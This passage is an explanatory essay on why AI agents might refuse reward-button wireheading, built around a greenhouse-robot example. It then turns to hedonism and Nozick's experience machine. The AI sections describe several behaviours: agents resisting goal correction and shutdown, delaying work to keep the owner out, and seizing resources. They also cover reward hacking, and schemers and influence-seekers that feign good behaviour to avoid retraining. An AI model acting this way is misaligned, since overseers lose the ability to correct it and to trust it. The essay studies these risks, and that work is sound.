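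The guarantee covers only the path the agent takes. A newly installed policy might behave terribly in situations it would never get itself into, and the theorem allows this because those situations aren't supposed to arise. The model also doesn't include anyone else who can change the agent. If a burglar presses the button while the robot is watering the tomatoes, the theorem doesn't cover what the robot does next.

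### The robot also refuses correction

The main objection to this view is that such an agent would also refuse to have mistaken goals corrected. Suppose the greenhouse owner mistakenly gave the robot a utility function that counts all healthy plants, including weeds, and now wants to install one that counts only tomatoes. With the new function the robot would pull up the weeds, and by its present count the greenhouse would produce only 0.2 a day, worth 2, compared with 6 if nothing changes. So the robot refuses the correction for the same reason that it refused the button.

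It would also go to some trouble to avoid being corrected. If neglecting the plants for ten days would keep the owner out for good, it should neglect them, because 6 units delayed by ten days are still worth about 2.1. Omohundro's chess robot similarly resists any attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess, and it resists being unplugged because it would then play none.

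Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe two others like it. Designers may want an agent to learn its goal over time. If it learns by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because its later functions might lead it to do things that score badly under its present one. The other problem is exploration. Designers often make an agent try random actions now and then, in case its picture of the world is wrong. If the greenhouse robot wastes one day in twenty on this, its average falls to 0.57 a day and tending is worth 5.7. A robot that trusts its present picture will turn off the random actions and gain 0.3, even though they might have shown that the picture was wrong.

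Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the conflict over correction with a small grid world, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1 by standing on one of two other squares.

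An ordinary reward maximizer sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A present-goal agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its behaviour leaves the switches alone, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third agent judges by its present goals but ignores how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, and it does what the user wants. It has no reason to avoid the user or go out of its way to reach the switches, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

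This is essentially the ignorant agent. Its indifference, which was a defect in the 2016 paper because the agent might damage itself, here lets the user correct it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An indifferent greenhouse robot wouldn't cross the room to press the goal-changing button if that meant getting less work done, but if the button were on the floor between the robot and the tap, the robot would step on it.

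### Can an agent refuse the button and accept correction?

One reply is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. It would aim to do what the owner really wants, and would treat what the owner says and does as evidence of what that is. When the owner says "only tomatoes", the robot keeps its final goal but learns that it has been pursuing it badly, so it has a reason to listen.

Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to want all plants or only tomatoes. Growing everything is worth 6 if the owner wants all plants and, for simplicity, 0 if the owner wants only tomatoes, so its average value is 3. Spending a day finding out what the owner wants and then growing that is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot should ask. In the grid world, this kind of agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. It would still refuse to press a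 button that fixes its reward at 1, because pressing it wouldn't help the agent learn what the owner wants.

This seems to me the best of the replies, but it depends heavily on what the designer makes the agent believe at the start.

If the robot starts out 95% sure that the owner wants all plants, growing everything is worth 5.7 and it won't take a day to ask. The designer also has to specify how the owner's words relate to the owner's wishes, because the agent never observes those wishes directly and so can't learn the relationship from experience. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong assumptions may judge a genuine correction to be uninformative and ignore it. An agent that badly wants to know the owner's wishes may go too far, for example by forcefully interrogating the owner.

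Another version avoids some of this by having the agent pursue the goal the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by manipulating the user, because its goal depends on what would have happened without the manipulation. But the agent has to predict accurately what goal the user would have given it, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made if it had followed the harmless policy.

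Another reply is to give the agent a goal that favors accepting correction. Bostrom allows for final goals about one's own goals, such as wanting to become an agent motivated by compassion. The greenhouse robot could likewise want to have whatever utility function its owner chooses. But it is hard to weigh this goal against everything else the robot wants. Accepting the tomato correction loses the robot 4 units, so a bonus of 3 for accepting it isn't enough. With a bonus of 5, accepting gives the robot 7 units, more than the 6 it gets if the owner never corrects it. The robot then has a reason to provoke corrections, perhaps by letting weeds grow where the owner will see them.

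A bonus of exactly 4 makes the robot indifferent. Yampolskiy describes a similar proposal by Stuart Armstrong, called utility indifference, and objects that an agent could get around it through indirect actions or with the help of other agents. Indifference is also fragile, since any small loss from being corrected would make the robot prefer to avoid it. The bonus must also apply only to genuine corrections by the owner, because if it applied to every change of goals, the robot would lose its reason to refuse the button.

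### Whether refusing shortcuts makes an AI more dangerous

Another argument is that we should be glad when machines take shortcuts. When Eurisko found a way to satisfy its goals by doing nothing, it wasted a night of computer time and harmed nobody. If a machine tends to stall like this once it is clever enough to fake its own success, it may never become clever enough to be dangerous. Teaching machines to refuse shortcuts would remove this protection without fixing any other mistakes in their goals.

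Whether an agent refuses such rewards might affect how many resources it seeks. Omohundro's chess robot has a goal about real games, so it leaves its register of wins alone. But Omohundro expects the same robot to break into computers and rob banks to get the resources to play more chess. A robot that was content to increase the number in the register might need far fewer resources.

The argument is weaker than it looks. An agent that wants reward also has to protect its supply of reward, which is why the greenhouse robot barred the door. Developers also have little use for a machine that stalls, so they will try to fix it, and the safeguard would last only until they did. Lenat fixed Eurisko by separating the code for its reward function from the code it could modify.

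The argument gives developers a reason to be careful about the order in which they solve these problems. If the greenhouse robot takes the shortcut, the owner finds it idle and some plants dead, whereas a robot that reliably refuses shortcuts but whose goal includes weeds will work hard and try to stop anyone from correcting it.

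## The view that a trained agent refuses rewards it has not learned to want

If the greenhouse robot learns from reward, its motives are whatever its training happens to produce. No designer writes in a goal such as getting reward or growing healthy plants. Whether the robot refuses the button depends on the motives it ends up with.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with reward doesn't generally make reward its main aim.

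### What reward does to a learner

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A greenhouse robot of this kind would choose a day with full reward and dead plants over a day with healthy plants and no reward. The definition is only about choices, so an agent can fit it without any inner representation of reward.

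Turner's argument starts from the fact that the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. If the robot notices a drooping tomato plant, turns on the hose and receives a reward of 0.6, the algorithm strengthens computations about drooping leaves and hoses. It can strengthen "do this because it will bring reward" only if a thought like that helped lead to the action. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something anyone would want.

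Suppose the robot learns that the button triggers one of these updates. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it can also foresee that it would stop tending plants, it has a reason to stay away. This is the same as the argument from present goals, except that the goals come from training. Turner thinks this argument explains why people usually don't wirehead. They have learned to care about things like dogs, and they don't want to become people who don't care about them.

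Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it favours agents that get a lot of it. Evolution favoured animals that spread their genes, but it didn't produce animals whose aim is to spread them. Training also favours wanting anything that always goes along with reward. If the robot receives reward exactly when the plants are healthy, wanting healthy plants earns it as much reward as wanting reward would.

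Some learning methods are proven to find the policy that gets the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how much each situation is worth and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. In Turner's version of the example, the resulting policy is to cross the world to take cocaine. For the robot, suppose the button is worth 10 and is three steps away from the tomatoes. The spot next to the button is worth 9 after one round of updates, the next spot is worth 8.1 after two, and the spot by the tomatoes is worth 7.29 after three. Staying to tend the tomatoes is worth only 6, so the robot sets off for the button.

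The proof requires correct values for every situation. A robot that learns from experience could get those values only by trying everything, and doing so would soon destroy it. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents, which have to leave many things untried.

Turner also argues that designers should think of reward as a schedule for strengthening some habits of thought over others, not as a statement of how good an outcome is. People who use reinforcement learning to describe human motivation have a similar difficulty. In lecture slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx says that whatever plays the part of reward in us has to be simple enough to be an innate signal and also has to be what we are trying to achieve. It isn't obvious that one thing can be both.

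In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. Like the simple rule that made the gardening robot more likely to water in the morning, these methods adjust the policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. Turner also expects capable agents to have some weaker desire for reward, and admits that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward because the essay uses pizza to explain its definition, although Turner doesn't think that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are the same thing.

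Turner still thinks the mistake has been harmful. In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner reports spending thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

### Agents that plan for reward

Some programs clearly do optimize reward. AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, is rewarded for winning, and it searches through possible moves and favors those it estimates will lead to a win. Turner's 2023 note leaves out programs like this. But a model-free method can also produce an agent that works out where the reward is and goes after it.

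Suppose a robot has two levers, and only one of them gives reward. We train a simple network without memory while the left lever gives the reward, and it learns to pull the left lever. If we then stop training and switch the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one. Now suppose we train a network with memory, show it its recent rewards, and switch the reward between the levers from time to time. If we switch the reward again after training stops, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing, and changes to the other one. The same algorithm trained both networks, but only the second learned to track reward.

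Some critics think that large language models are planners too, because they learn so much about the world from text, and that people also plan, at least when a decision is important. For example, if you tell someone that you have moved the cheese, they go straight to the new place. According to one version of this view, people aim at reward but are bad at it. They imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each would be, so someone might refuse heroin because the misery of addiction is easy to picture.

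The levers show that we can't infer what an agent wants from the type of algorithm that trained it. They don't show that the agent would choose reward over plants, because they offer only reward. The claim about people is hard to test, since some vivid image could explain almost any refusal. It does suggest that people should want a safe and lasting artificial high more as they get better at reasoning, but many clever people say they wouldn't want one.

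In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict how a reward will change it must also be able to predict the reward. He argued that any sensible planner would then pursue the reward unless something else weighed against it. Turner replied that long before anyone knew about reward circuits, people noticed that indulging a vice makes it stronger. A simpler answer is that an agent can predict a reward without wanting it.

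Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He argued that an agent that does whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more than one that just tries to do the task, so training should gradually favour the reward-seeking agent. He thinks an agent could plausibly learn to want the task itself only if reward matched the task perfectly, which he calls "an extremely strong condition."

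Suppose the owner's camera scores wet, shiny leaves slightly too high. A robot that cares about the plants earns a reward of 0.6 a day. A robot that thinks about how the camera scores leaves also mists them, and earns 0.65. Training will then tend to favour the second robot, and most real reward functions probably have errors like this.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied that training doesn't always produce the policy that earns slightly more reward. Other features of the algorithm can favour a policy that earns less, and a clever agent may avoid situations that would change what it wants. Byrnes prefers a softer version of Turner's claim, that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

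### A planner and an editor of its desires

Byrnes had already described how this could work in an agent that plans. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the planner has a model of the world and a set of desires about the things in it, and it picks whichever plan it finds most desirable. It can't look up how much reward an untried plan would bring, so it relies on what it has learned from past rewards.

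The other part is a simple updating process, which Byrnes calls a demon. It compares how desirable the planner found a situation with the reward that arrives. When the two differ, it edits the planner's desires to reduce the difference. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it follows rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the planner is thinking about at the time.

Suppose a new greenhouse robot is looking at ripe tomatoes when it first receives a reward of 0.6. It expected no reward, so the surprise is 0.6. If each update halves the gap between the expected and actual reward, the desirability of ripe tomatoes rises to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, approaching 0.6. Eventually the robot predicts the reward almost exactly when it sees ripe tomatoes, and the updates nearly stop.

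The planner and the updating process together make up a reward-maximizing system. But the planner decides whether to press the button, and its goal is ripe tomatoes.

The planner could come to want reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, which is wanting nothing else. If the desire to feel good is a rough human equivalent, almost everyone has the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one.

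Byrnes gives two reasons why the reward signal might not become desirable. The first is that the signal arrives too late to get much of the credit if credit goes mainly to whatever the planner had in mind just before the surprise.

The second reason, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers", is that the first thing to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit. Suppose the robot already wants ripe tomatoes when it finds out that a number in its memory also predicts its reward. The tomatoes already predict all 0.6 of the reward, so there is no surprise and the number gets no credit. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. Byrnes gives the example of a child who likes candy and later learns that candy causes certain signals in the brain, but doesn't crave the signals as a result.

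The protection isn't complete. Byrnes thinks the updating process might favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas, so a light that came on just before each reward could become desirable. The tomatoes also keep the credit only while they predict the reward well. If the camera gives too little reward on cloudy days, the surprises continue, and something that predicts the reward better could get the credit instead. Christiano's problem of the imperfect match therefore arises in Byrnes's model too.

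Even a robot with a weak drive for reward can choose to press the button if the reward is large enough. Suppose the robot values a plan by adding the number of plants it produces to *w* times the reward it brings. Tending is worth 6 + 6*w* and pressing the original button is worth 10*w*, so the robot presses only if *w* is more than 1.5. If *w* is 0.5, tending is worth 9 and pressing is worth 5, so the robot tends the plants. But pressing a button that gave 3 units of reward a day would be worth 30*w*, and the robot would press it if *w* were more than 0.25, so a robot with a *w* of 0.5 would press this one.

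### Before and after the first dose

Heroin is a common example in this debate. Most people know it is intensely pleasurable and could probably get some, but they do not want to because they expect addiction would ruin other things they care about.

Byrnes explains such cases in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), a response to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. The brain's reward function would score an addictive drug highly, but a person's learned value function scores it badly. People use the value function to choose between plans, so they avoid the drug. Byrnes warns that an AI might similarly refuse rewards that its designers were counting on to shape it, or edit its own reward function to match what it already wants.

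In the comments, someone asked why a mathematician would refuse a drug that made them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes thought it depended on what the drug did. The mathematician might well take it if they expected it to bring them real insight and admiration for some other result. They would refuse if it only gave them a false memory of the proof, because they would gain no insight or admiration. They would also refuse if it produced the good feeling directly, since that would be much like taking cocaine.

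The commenter thought that as an artificial learner became more intelligent, its desires would drift towards the reward signal. A very simple agent might enjoy watching a video of its reward button being pressed. A smarter one would want someone to press the real button. A still smarter one would realize that a wire connects the button to its own reward circuit, and would start to care about the wire. The commenter thought it would be very hard to make an agent just smart enough to stop at the button. The commenter also suspected that people care about the real world because evolution made them that way, and that their own reward learning alone couldn't have made them care about it.

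Byrnes replied that the video would lose its appeal because no reward follows it. The wire is different because it would produce reward. But the agent might understand the wire perfectly, and even wire up similar buttons for its own projects, without wanting to bypass the real one. By its current values, bypassing it would destroy the best thing in the world and brainwash the agent into no longer caring about it. If the agent tried the wire once, its value function would change and it would want to do it again. Until then, the agent judges the plan by its old value function. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can get hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works.

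We can see the difference if we give the greenhouse robot a button that it can release at the end of the day. It gets 1 unit of reward for a day with the button pressed, but neglects the plants that day. At first, the robot values such a day at 0 and a day of tending at 0.6, though it may already know exactly how much reward the button gives. When it presses the button once, the reward is 1 higher than the value it had assigned, and the update closes half of that gap. The button day is now worth 0.5, so the robot still prefers tending. After a second press the value is 0.75, and the robot prefers the button.

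Byrnes seems right that knowledge alone doesn't create the desire. Learning about the wire brings no reward, so it gives the updating process nothing to learn from. But the commenter is right to call the situation delicate, because the value function can judge a plan unlike anything in its training only by extending what it has learned. If the robot wants something like "whatever makes the reward come", rather than the button itself, shorting the wire may look good to it before it has ever tried it. Byrnes says only that the agent won't necessarily want to short the wire, and grants in *Reward button alignment* that it's always hard to predict how a learned function will apply to new situations.

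### When the agent doesn't choose the first dose

The argument about heroin assumes that the agent decides whether to try it. But an agent that explores at random may press the button by accident.

Suppose the robot can reach ten controls, one of which is the day-long button, and it picks a control at random on 5% of its turns. The chance of an accidental press is only 0.5% per turn, but over 1,000 turns the robot has about a 96% chance of pressing the button by accident at least twice, which is enough to make it prefer the button. A single accidental press of the original button would end the tending forever, whatever the robot wanted.

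Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from small children. A young robot lacks the foresight to avoid the button, and any desire that would oppose pressing it is still weak. An older robot might stop taking random actions near the button, if its design allows this. It could also learn about the danger by watching another robot press the button and let its plants die, much as people can learn about heroin without trying it.

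Someone else might also give the agent the reward without asking. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers a designer who gets an AI hooked on a reward button and then offers to press it in exchange for work. Byrnes thinks this would probably work for a while, but that it is a terrible plan because the AI would eventually try to seize the button. Since telling the AI about the button wouldn't be enough to get it hooked, the designer would have to press it a few times and let the AI see it go down just before each reward.

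The designer would also have to make sure the AI's other drives were weaker, or remove them. A commenter pointed out that drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that this is because they still want other things. An agent without other desires would be more like someone with severe depression, for whom everything else has lost its appeal.

So an unasked-for reward can give an agent a new desire without making it give in to it. If the greenhouse robot starts to want the button but still cares more about the plants, it could ask the owner to lock the button away. Human addiction provides a lot of evidence on the separate question of whether the robot would stick to that plan when the button was in front of it.

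### Motives that training favours

An agent may refuse the button at first and still change as training continues. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes a way to predict which motives will survive. We take a possible motive, work out what it would make the AI do in training, and ask whether doing that would give the motive more influence over the AI's behaviour when developers deploy it. If so, training tends to favour the motive, whatever the AI wanted to begin with.

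In the simplest version of the model, several different motives can do equally well. Mallen calls an AI a "fitness-seeker" if it wants that influence for its own sake, or wants a close cause of it, such as reward. A "schemer" has some other long-term goal, and earns reward so that training won't remove its influence before it can pursue that goal. An AI could also have several narrow motives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour. The greenhouse robot might like ripe tomatoes, wet leaves and a clean camera lens, without caring about reward.

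The motive the owner intended may not be among those that earn the most reward. If the camera overrates wet leaves, a robot that only wants healthy plants earns 0.05 less reward a day than it could.

Mallen thinks a patchwork of motives will do worse if the AI faces many kinds of task, because each new kind may need a new motive, while "find out what earns reward and do it" works for all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this idea with a mathematical toy model in which an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about its reward or by using ordinary skill.

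For a simpler calculation, suppose the robot reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts at a task and succeeds in 80% of those, while ordinary gardening succeeds 60% of the time. If each approach spreads in proportion to its success, the odds of reasoning about reward rise by a third in every round, and after 16 rounds the robot does so in half of its attempts. But if ordinary gardening reaches an 80% success rate after five rounds, reasoning about reward loses its advantage when the robot is using it in only about 4% of attempts.

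In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant. Learning how to satisfy the grader on one task may help on others, whereas learning to prune tomatoes doesn't help with bookkeeping. The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Both are plausible, but the paper only proposes experiments to test its model.

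A "reward-seeker" in this model also differs slightly from Turner's reward optimizer. It habitually thinks about how to get reward and acts accordingly, but it may behave well when there is no grader, perhaps by considering what a good grader would want. So we can't conclude that it would sacrifice the plants for the button.

Mallen calls selection a "crucial but not overriding factor", because training doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. Many current models probably never tried some of the reward hacks that would have been rewarded in training, so training couldn't reinforce those hacks. An AI that developers catch and penalize for a trick early in training may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) makes the related point that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it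 happens to try first. The greenhouse robot may go on wanting healthy plants because it never discovers that misting the leaves earns reward.

### Refusing in order to stay in use

Mallen's later Redwood Research essay, *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), suggests that an agent could refuse a reward without caring about the task. It distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One wants as much reward as possible on the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward). Another wants only the reward that the algorithm credits to its current action. These two normally behave identically if a single reward comes at the end of the episode. A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to keep influencing the AI's behaviour and will give up reward to do so.

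Mallen describes an "honest test" that could reveal the first kind. The developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if it knows the developers may then decide not to use it, while an influence-seeker should refuse for that reason. The test depends on the AI believing the offer, but it might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it not to accept.

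Suppose the owner has three greenhouse robots and openly offers each one the button, adding that any robot that presses it will lose its place in the greenhouse tomorrow. The first wants healthy plants and refuses. The second wants as much reward as it can get today, so it presses the button. The third wants to keep its place, so it also refuses.

Training the robots not to press the button may get rid of the second kind, but it does not favour the first kind over the third. Redwood Research warns that training against visible reward-seeking could produce influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect. To tell the first kind from the third, the owner would have to offer a choice in which a robot could keep its place only by letting the plants die, and the robots would have to believe the choice was real.

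## The view that refusing pleasure is a mistake

An agent can refuse a pleasure and be wrong to do so. Hedonists think this happens whenever someone turns down the greatest pleasure available for the sake of some other goal. They think other goals are worth pursuing only because of the pleasure they lead to, so someone who gives up the pleasure to keep the goal has mistaken a means for an end.

This view is about what is good for an agent, and it doesn't predict what the agent will do. It also concerns only felt pleasure, which a number in a computer may not produce. So suppose from here on that the greenhouse robot is conscious, and that each unit of reward brings it one unit of pleasure. Pressing the button then gives the robot 10 units of pleasure, and tending the plants gives it 6.

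### What hedonists claim

In the survey article *Hedonism*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood separates hedonism about value from psychological hedonism. Hedonism about value is the view that only more pleasure or less pain makes a life, or the world, better in itself. Pleasures of every kind count, from eating chocolate to solving a problem or helping a friend. Psychological hedonism is the view that the only thing people desire for its own sake is their own pleasure.

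Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued that only pleasure is good for people because it is the only thing they desire for its own sake. Heathwood reports that almost everyone now rejects this argument, including hedonists. People seem to desire other things for their own sake, such as their children's happiness, and some of what they want will happen only after they are dead. The argument also needs a further premise, that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for that person. This premise bases a person's good on desire, as a rival theory to hedonism does.

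Hedonists are better off without the psychological claim. They can accept that the robot sincerely wants healthy plants for their own sake, and reply that healthy plants have no value in themselves. Roger Crisp, a present-day defender of hedonism, argues this way in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a workshop draft. He also allows that there may be moral or aesthetic values that aren't good *for* anyone. A hedonist who agrees could think the robot's refusal was bad for the robot and still admire it.

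Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a particular feeling, while others think an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes it or wants it for how it feels. Crisp's draft favoured the second account, but *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), the published paper, defended the older idea that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". On the second account, the robot gets no pleasure from a signal that leaves it indifferent, however large the number, so it loses nothing by refusing the button. On the first, the signal could make the robot's life better even if the robot didn't care about it at all, which is hard to believe.

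### The case for pleasure

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick claimed that when we consider the matter calmly, "in a cool hour", we can justify the importance we give to knowledge, freedom or beauty only by pointing to the happiness they bring to sentient beings.

He also argued that common sense praises these things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. Few people would still want a form of freedom if they were certain it did not tend to make anyone happier. People admire science most when it has proved fruitful, and they complain of wasted effort when a line of research looks useless.

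Sidgwick then challenged anyone who rejected this conclusion to offer a better one. Someone who values truth and beauty as well as pleasure has to decide how much truth to give up for beauty, and how much pain to accept for either. Sidgwick had found no systematic way to do this except to measure everything by happiness.

A thought experiment in Heathwood's survey supports the same conclusion. Imagine someone who has friends, knowledge and great achievements but neither enjoys them nor has any interest in them. It is hard to believe that they make this person's life better. Hedonists can also explain why such things seem valuable in themselves, since we may easily mistake a very reliable source of pleasure for something good in its own right. For example, the robot may have enjoyed the sight of ripe tomatoes so often that it now thinks the tomatoes themselves are good.

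Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that we learn what "good in itself" means from pleasant experiences. Rawlette imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only by calling one good and the other bad. The philosopher G. E. Moore had objected that we can always sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette replies that the question makes sense only because "good" can also mean good in its effects, or good on the whole.

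Rawlette also describes the work of Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people who couldn't feel pain in their hands and feet because of leprosy. The sensors warned patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on. Brand then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that a warning has to feel bad to make us act. The pain did make the patients act, but they stopped the signal instead of protecting their fingers.

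These arguments make a better case that pleasure is good in itself than that nothing else is. The example of the person who enjoys nothing may show that friendship has no value without enjoyment, but perhaps friendship and enjoyment together are the most valuable thing. The pattern Sidgwick noticed can also be explained by people's tendency to enjoy things they already think are worthwhile. A gardener, for example, may be pleased by a good crop because she cares about the plants. Someone with several values can compare them by giving each a weight, though it is hard to say what the weights should be.

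Sidgwick's hedonism also counts everyone's happiness equally, so it doesn't always imply that the robot should press the button. Suppose the tomatoes bring the owner's family 0.5 units of pleasure a day. Tending then gives the robot 6 units and the family 5, for a total of 11, compared with 10 from the button. Sidgwick would therefore tell the robot to keep tending, although a hedonist who counts only the robot's pleasure would tell it to press.

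### Means and ends in a decision system

Yudkowsky argues in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people get confused about means and ends because English uses "want" for both. He describes a simple decision system that keeps them apart. In his example, someone's sister has pneumonia, and the system has four parts:

- the possible outcomes, which are that she lives or that she dies;
- the possible actions, which are to give her penicillin or not;
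- a utility function, which assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying;
- a conditional probability function, which gives her a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it.

The system calculates the expected utility (EU) of each action by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adding up the results:

EU(action) = the sum, over every outcome, of U(outcome) × P(outcome, given the action)

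Penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, while doing nothing scores 0.3, so the system gives her the penicillin.

The terminal values are in the utility function, which has no term for penicillin. Penicillin matters only because of the probabilities. If the system came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would withhold the drug without any change to its utility function.

This simple system goes straight from actions to outcomes, so it has no intermediate goals. A planner that represents longer chains of causes can use instrumental values as shortcuts. For example, if getting into the car usually leads to the shop, the planner can work out how to get into the car without factoring in the shop each time. But it has to drop the shortcut when getting into the car would no longer lead to the shop, for example because its way of getting in would wreck the car.

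Yudkowsky uses the system against a philosopher who says that a mother helps her son only for her own happiness. Suppose she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she must have acted for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a "type error", like giving a computer program one kind of data when it needs another. The importance she attached to pushing him is the expected utility of an action, which she calculated from the utility of an outcome in which her son lives. Imagining him alive was a necessary part of making the plan, but her goal was to save him.

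This is a good argument against psychological hedonism. It doesn't refute hedonism about value, because the system would work just as well with a utility function that counts only pleasant states of mind, and the four parts don't determine which utility function to choose. Yudkowsky himself points out that nobody opens car doors all day as if that were worth doing for its own sake. A hedonist could use the same example, because the hedonist thinks the robot is doing something similar when it gives up pleasure to tend plants.

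### Three utility functions for the greenhouse

The robot's choice depends on where pleasure comes into its utility function. Suppose first that it values only plants, and that pleasure is useful only as a means to producing them. The owner offers it a day of pleasant rest, after which it will produce 0.7 units of healthy plants a day instead of 0.6. It produces nothing on the day of rest, so accepting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, compared with 6 for carrying on, and the robot should rest. If the rest raised its output only to 0.65, accepting would be worth 5.85 and it should decline. In both cases, it should still refuse the button.

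Now suppose that pleasure is one of its terminal values, with a weight of *w* beside the plants. The arithmetic is the same as for the weak desire for reward in the last section, so the robot presses the original button only if *w* is more than 1.5. If the button gives *p* units of pleasure a day instead of 1, the robot presses once

p > 0.6 + 0.6/w.

It takes 1.8 units of pleasure a day to tempt the robot when *w* is 0.5, and 6.6 when *w* is 0.1. Some amount will be enough however little weight the robot gives to pleasure, unless the button can only give so much. So a person who values pleasure but would refuse it however much was offered must be weighing it differently, perhaps by counting each extra unit for less than the last.

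Finally, if the robot's own pleasure is its only terminal value, it always presses the original button.

Most people's utility functions, if they have them, are much harder to inspect. Pleasure usually comes with the things that cause it, so to find out which of them someone values, we have to imagine a case with one but not the other.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick invented a famous case of this kind in 1974. He asked whether you would plug into a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are really floating in a tank.

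Nozick revised the case in 1989 to rule out some easy excuses for refusing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes this later version, in which you would plug in for the rest of your life and wouldn't remember having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

If pleasure is the only thing that is good for you, and Nozick's experience machine gives you more of it, then plugging in would be best for you. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

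The refusal doesn't prove anything about value, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Contact with reality matters to many people for its own sake, and perhaps the best explanation is that it really is valuable. This version of the argument assumes that people refuse because they value contact with reality, but they may have other reasons.

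Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman, which Heathwood also discusses, supports the same point without the machine. The man dies happy, believing that he has a thriving business and a loving family, but his partner has been stealing from the company, his wife has been unfaithful, and his children despise him. Hedonists have to say his life went as well for him as if his beliefs had been true. One reply is that he failed at many of the things he was trying to do, which is a defect in his life but may not have made it worse *for him*. This seems possible, but I doubt many people would be satisfied with this reply if they discovered that the life was their own.

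### Testing the machine on people

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question in an experiment published in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all their lives, and to choose whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that when he told them nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it. When he told them that in real life they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did. When he told them that they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, 13% did.

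De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may be avoiding risk.

According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), each of these groups had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. De Brigard also didn't ask similar students about Nozick's original machine. About half the students in the first two groups were willing to give up the only life they had ever known, which is more than we would expect if people just wanted things to stay as they are. The prison result shows that people will give up reality to avoid misery, but this doesn't mean that reality has no value for them.

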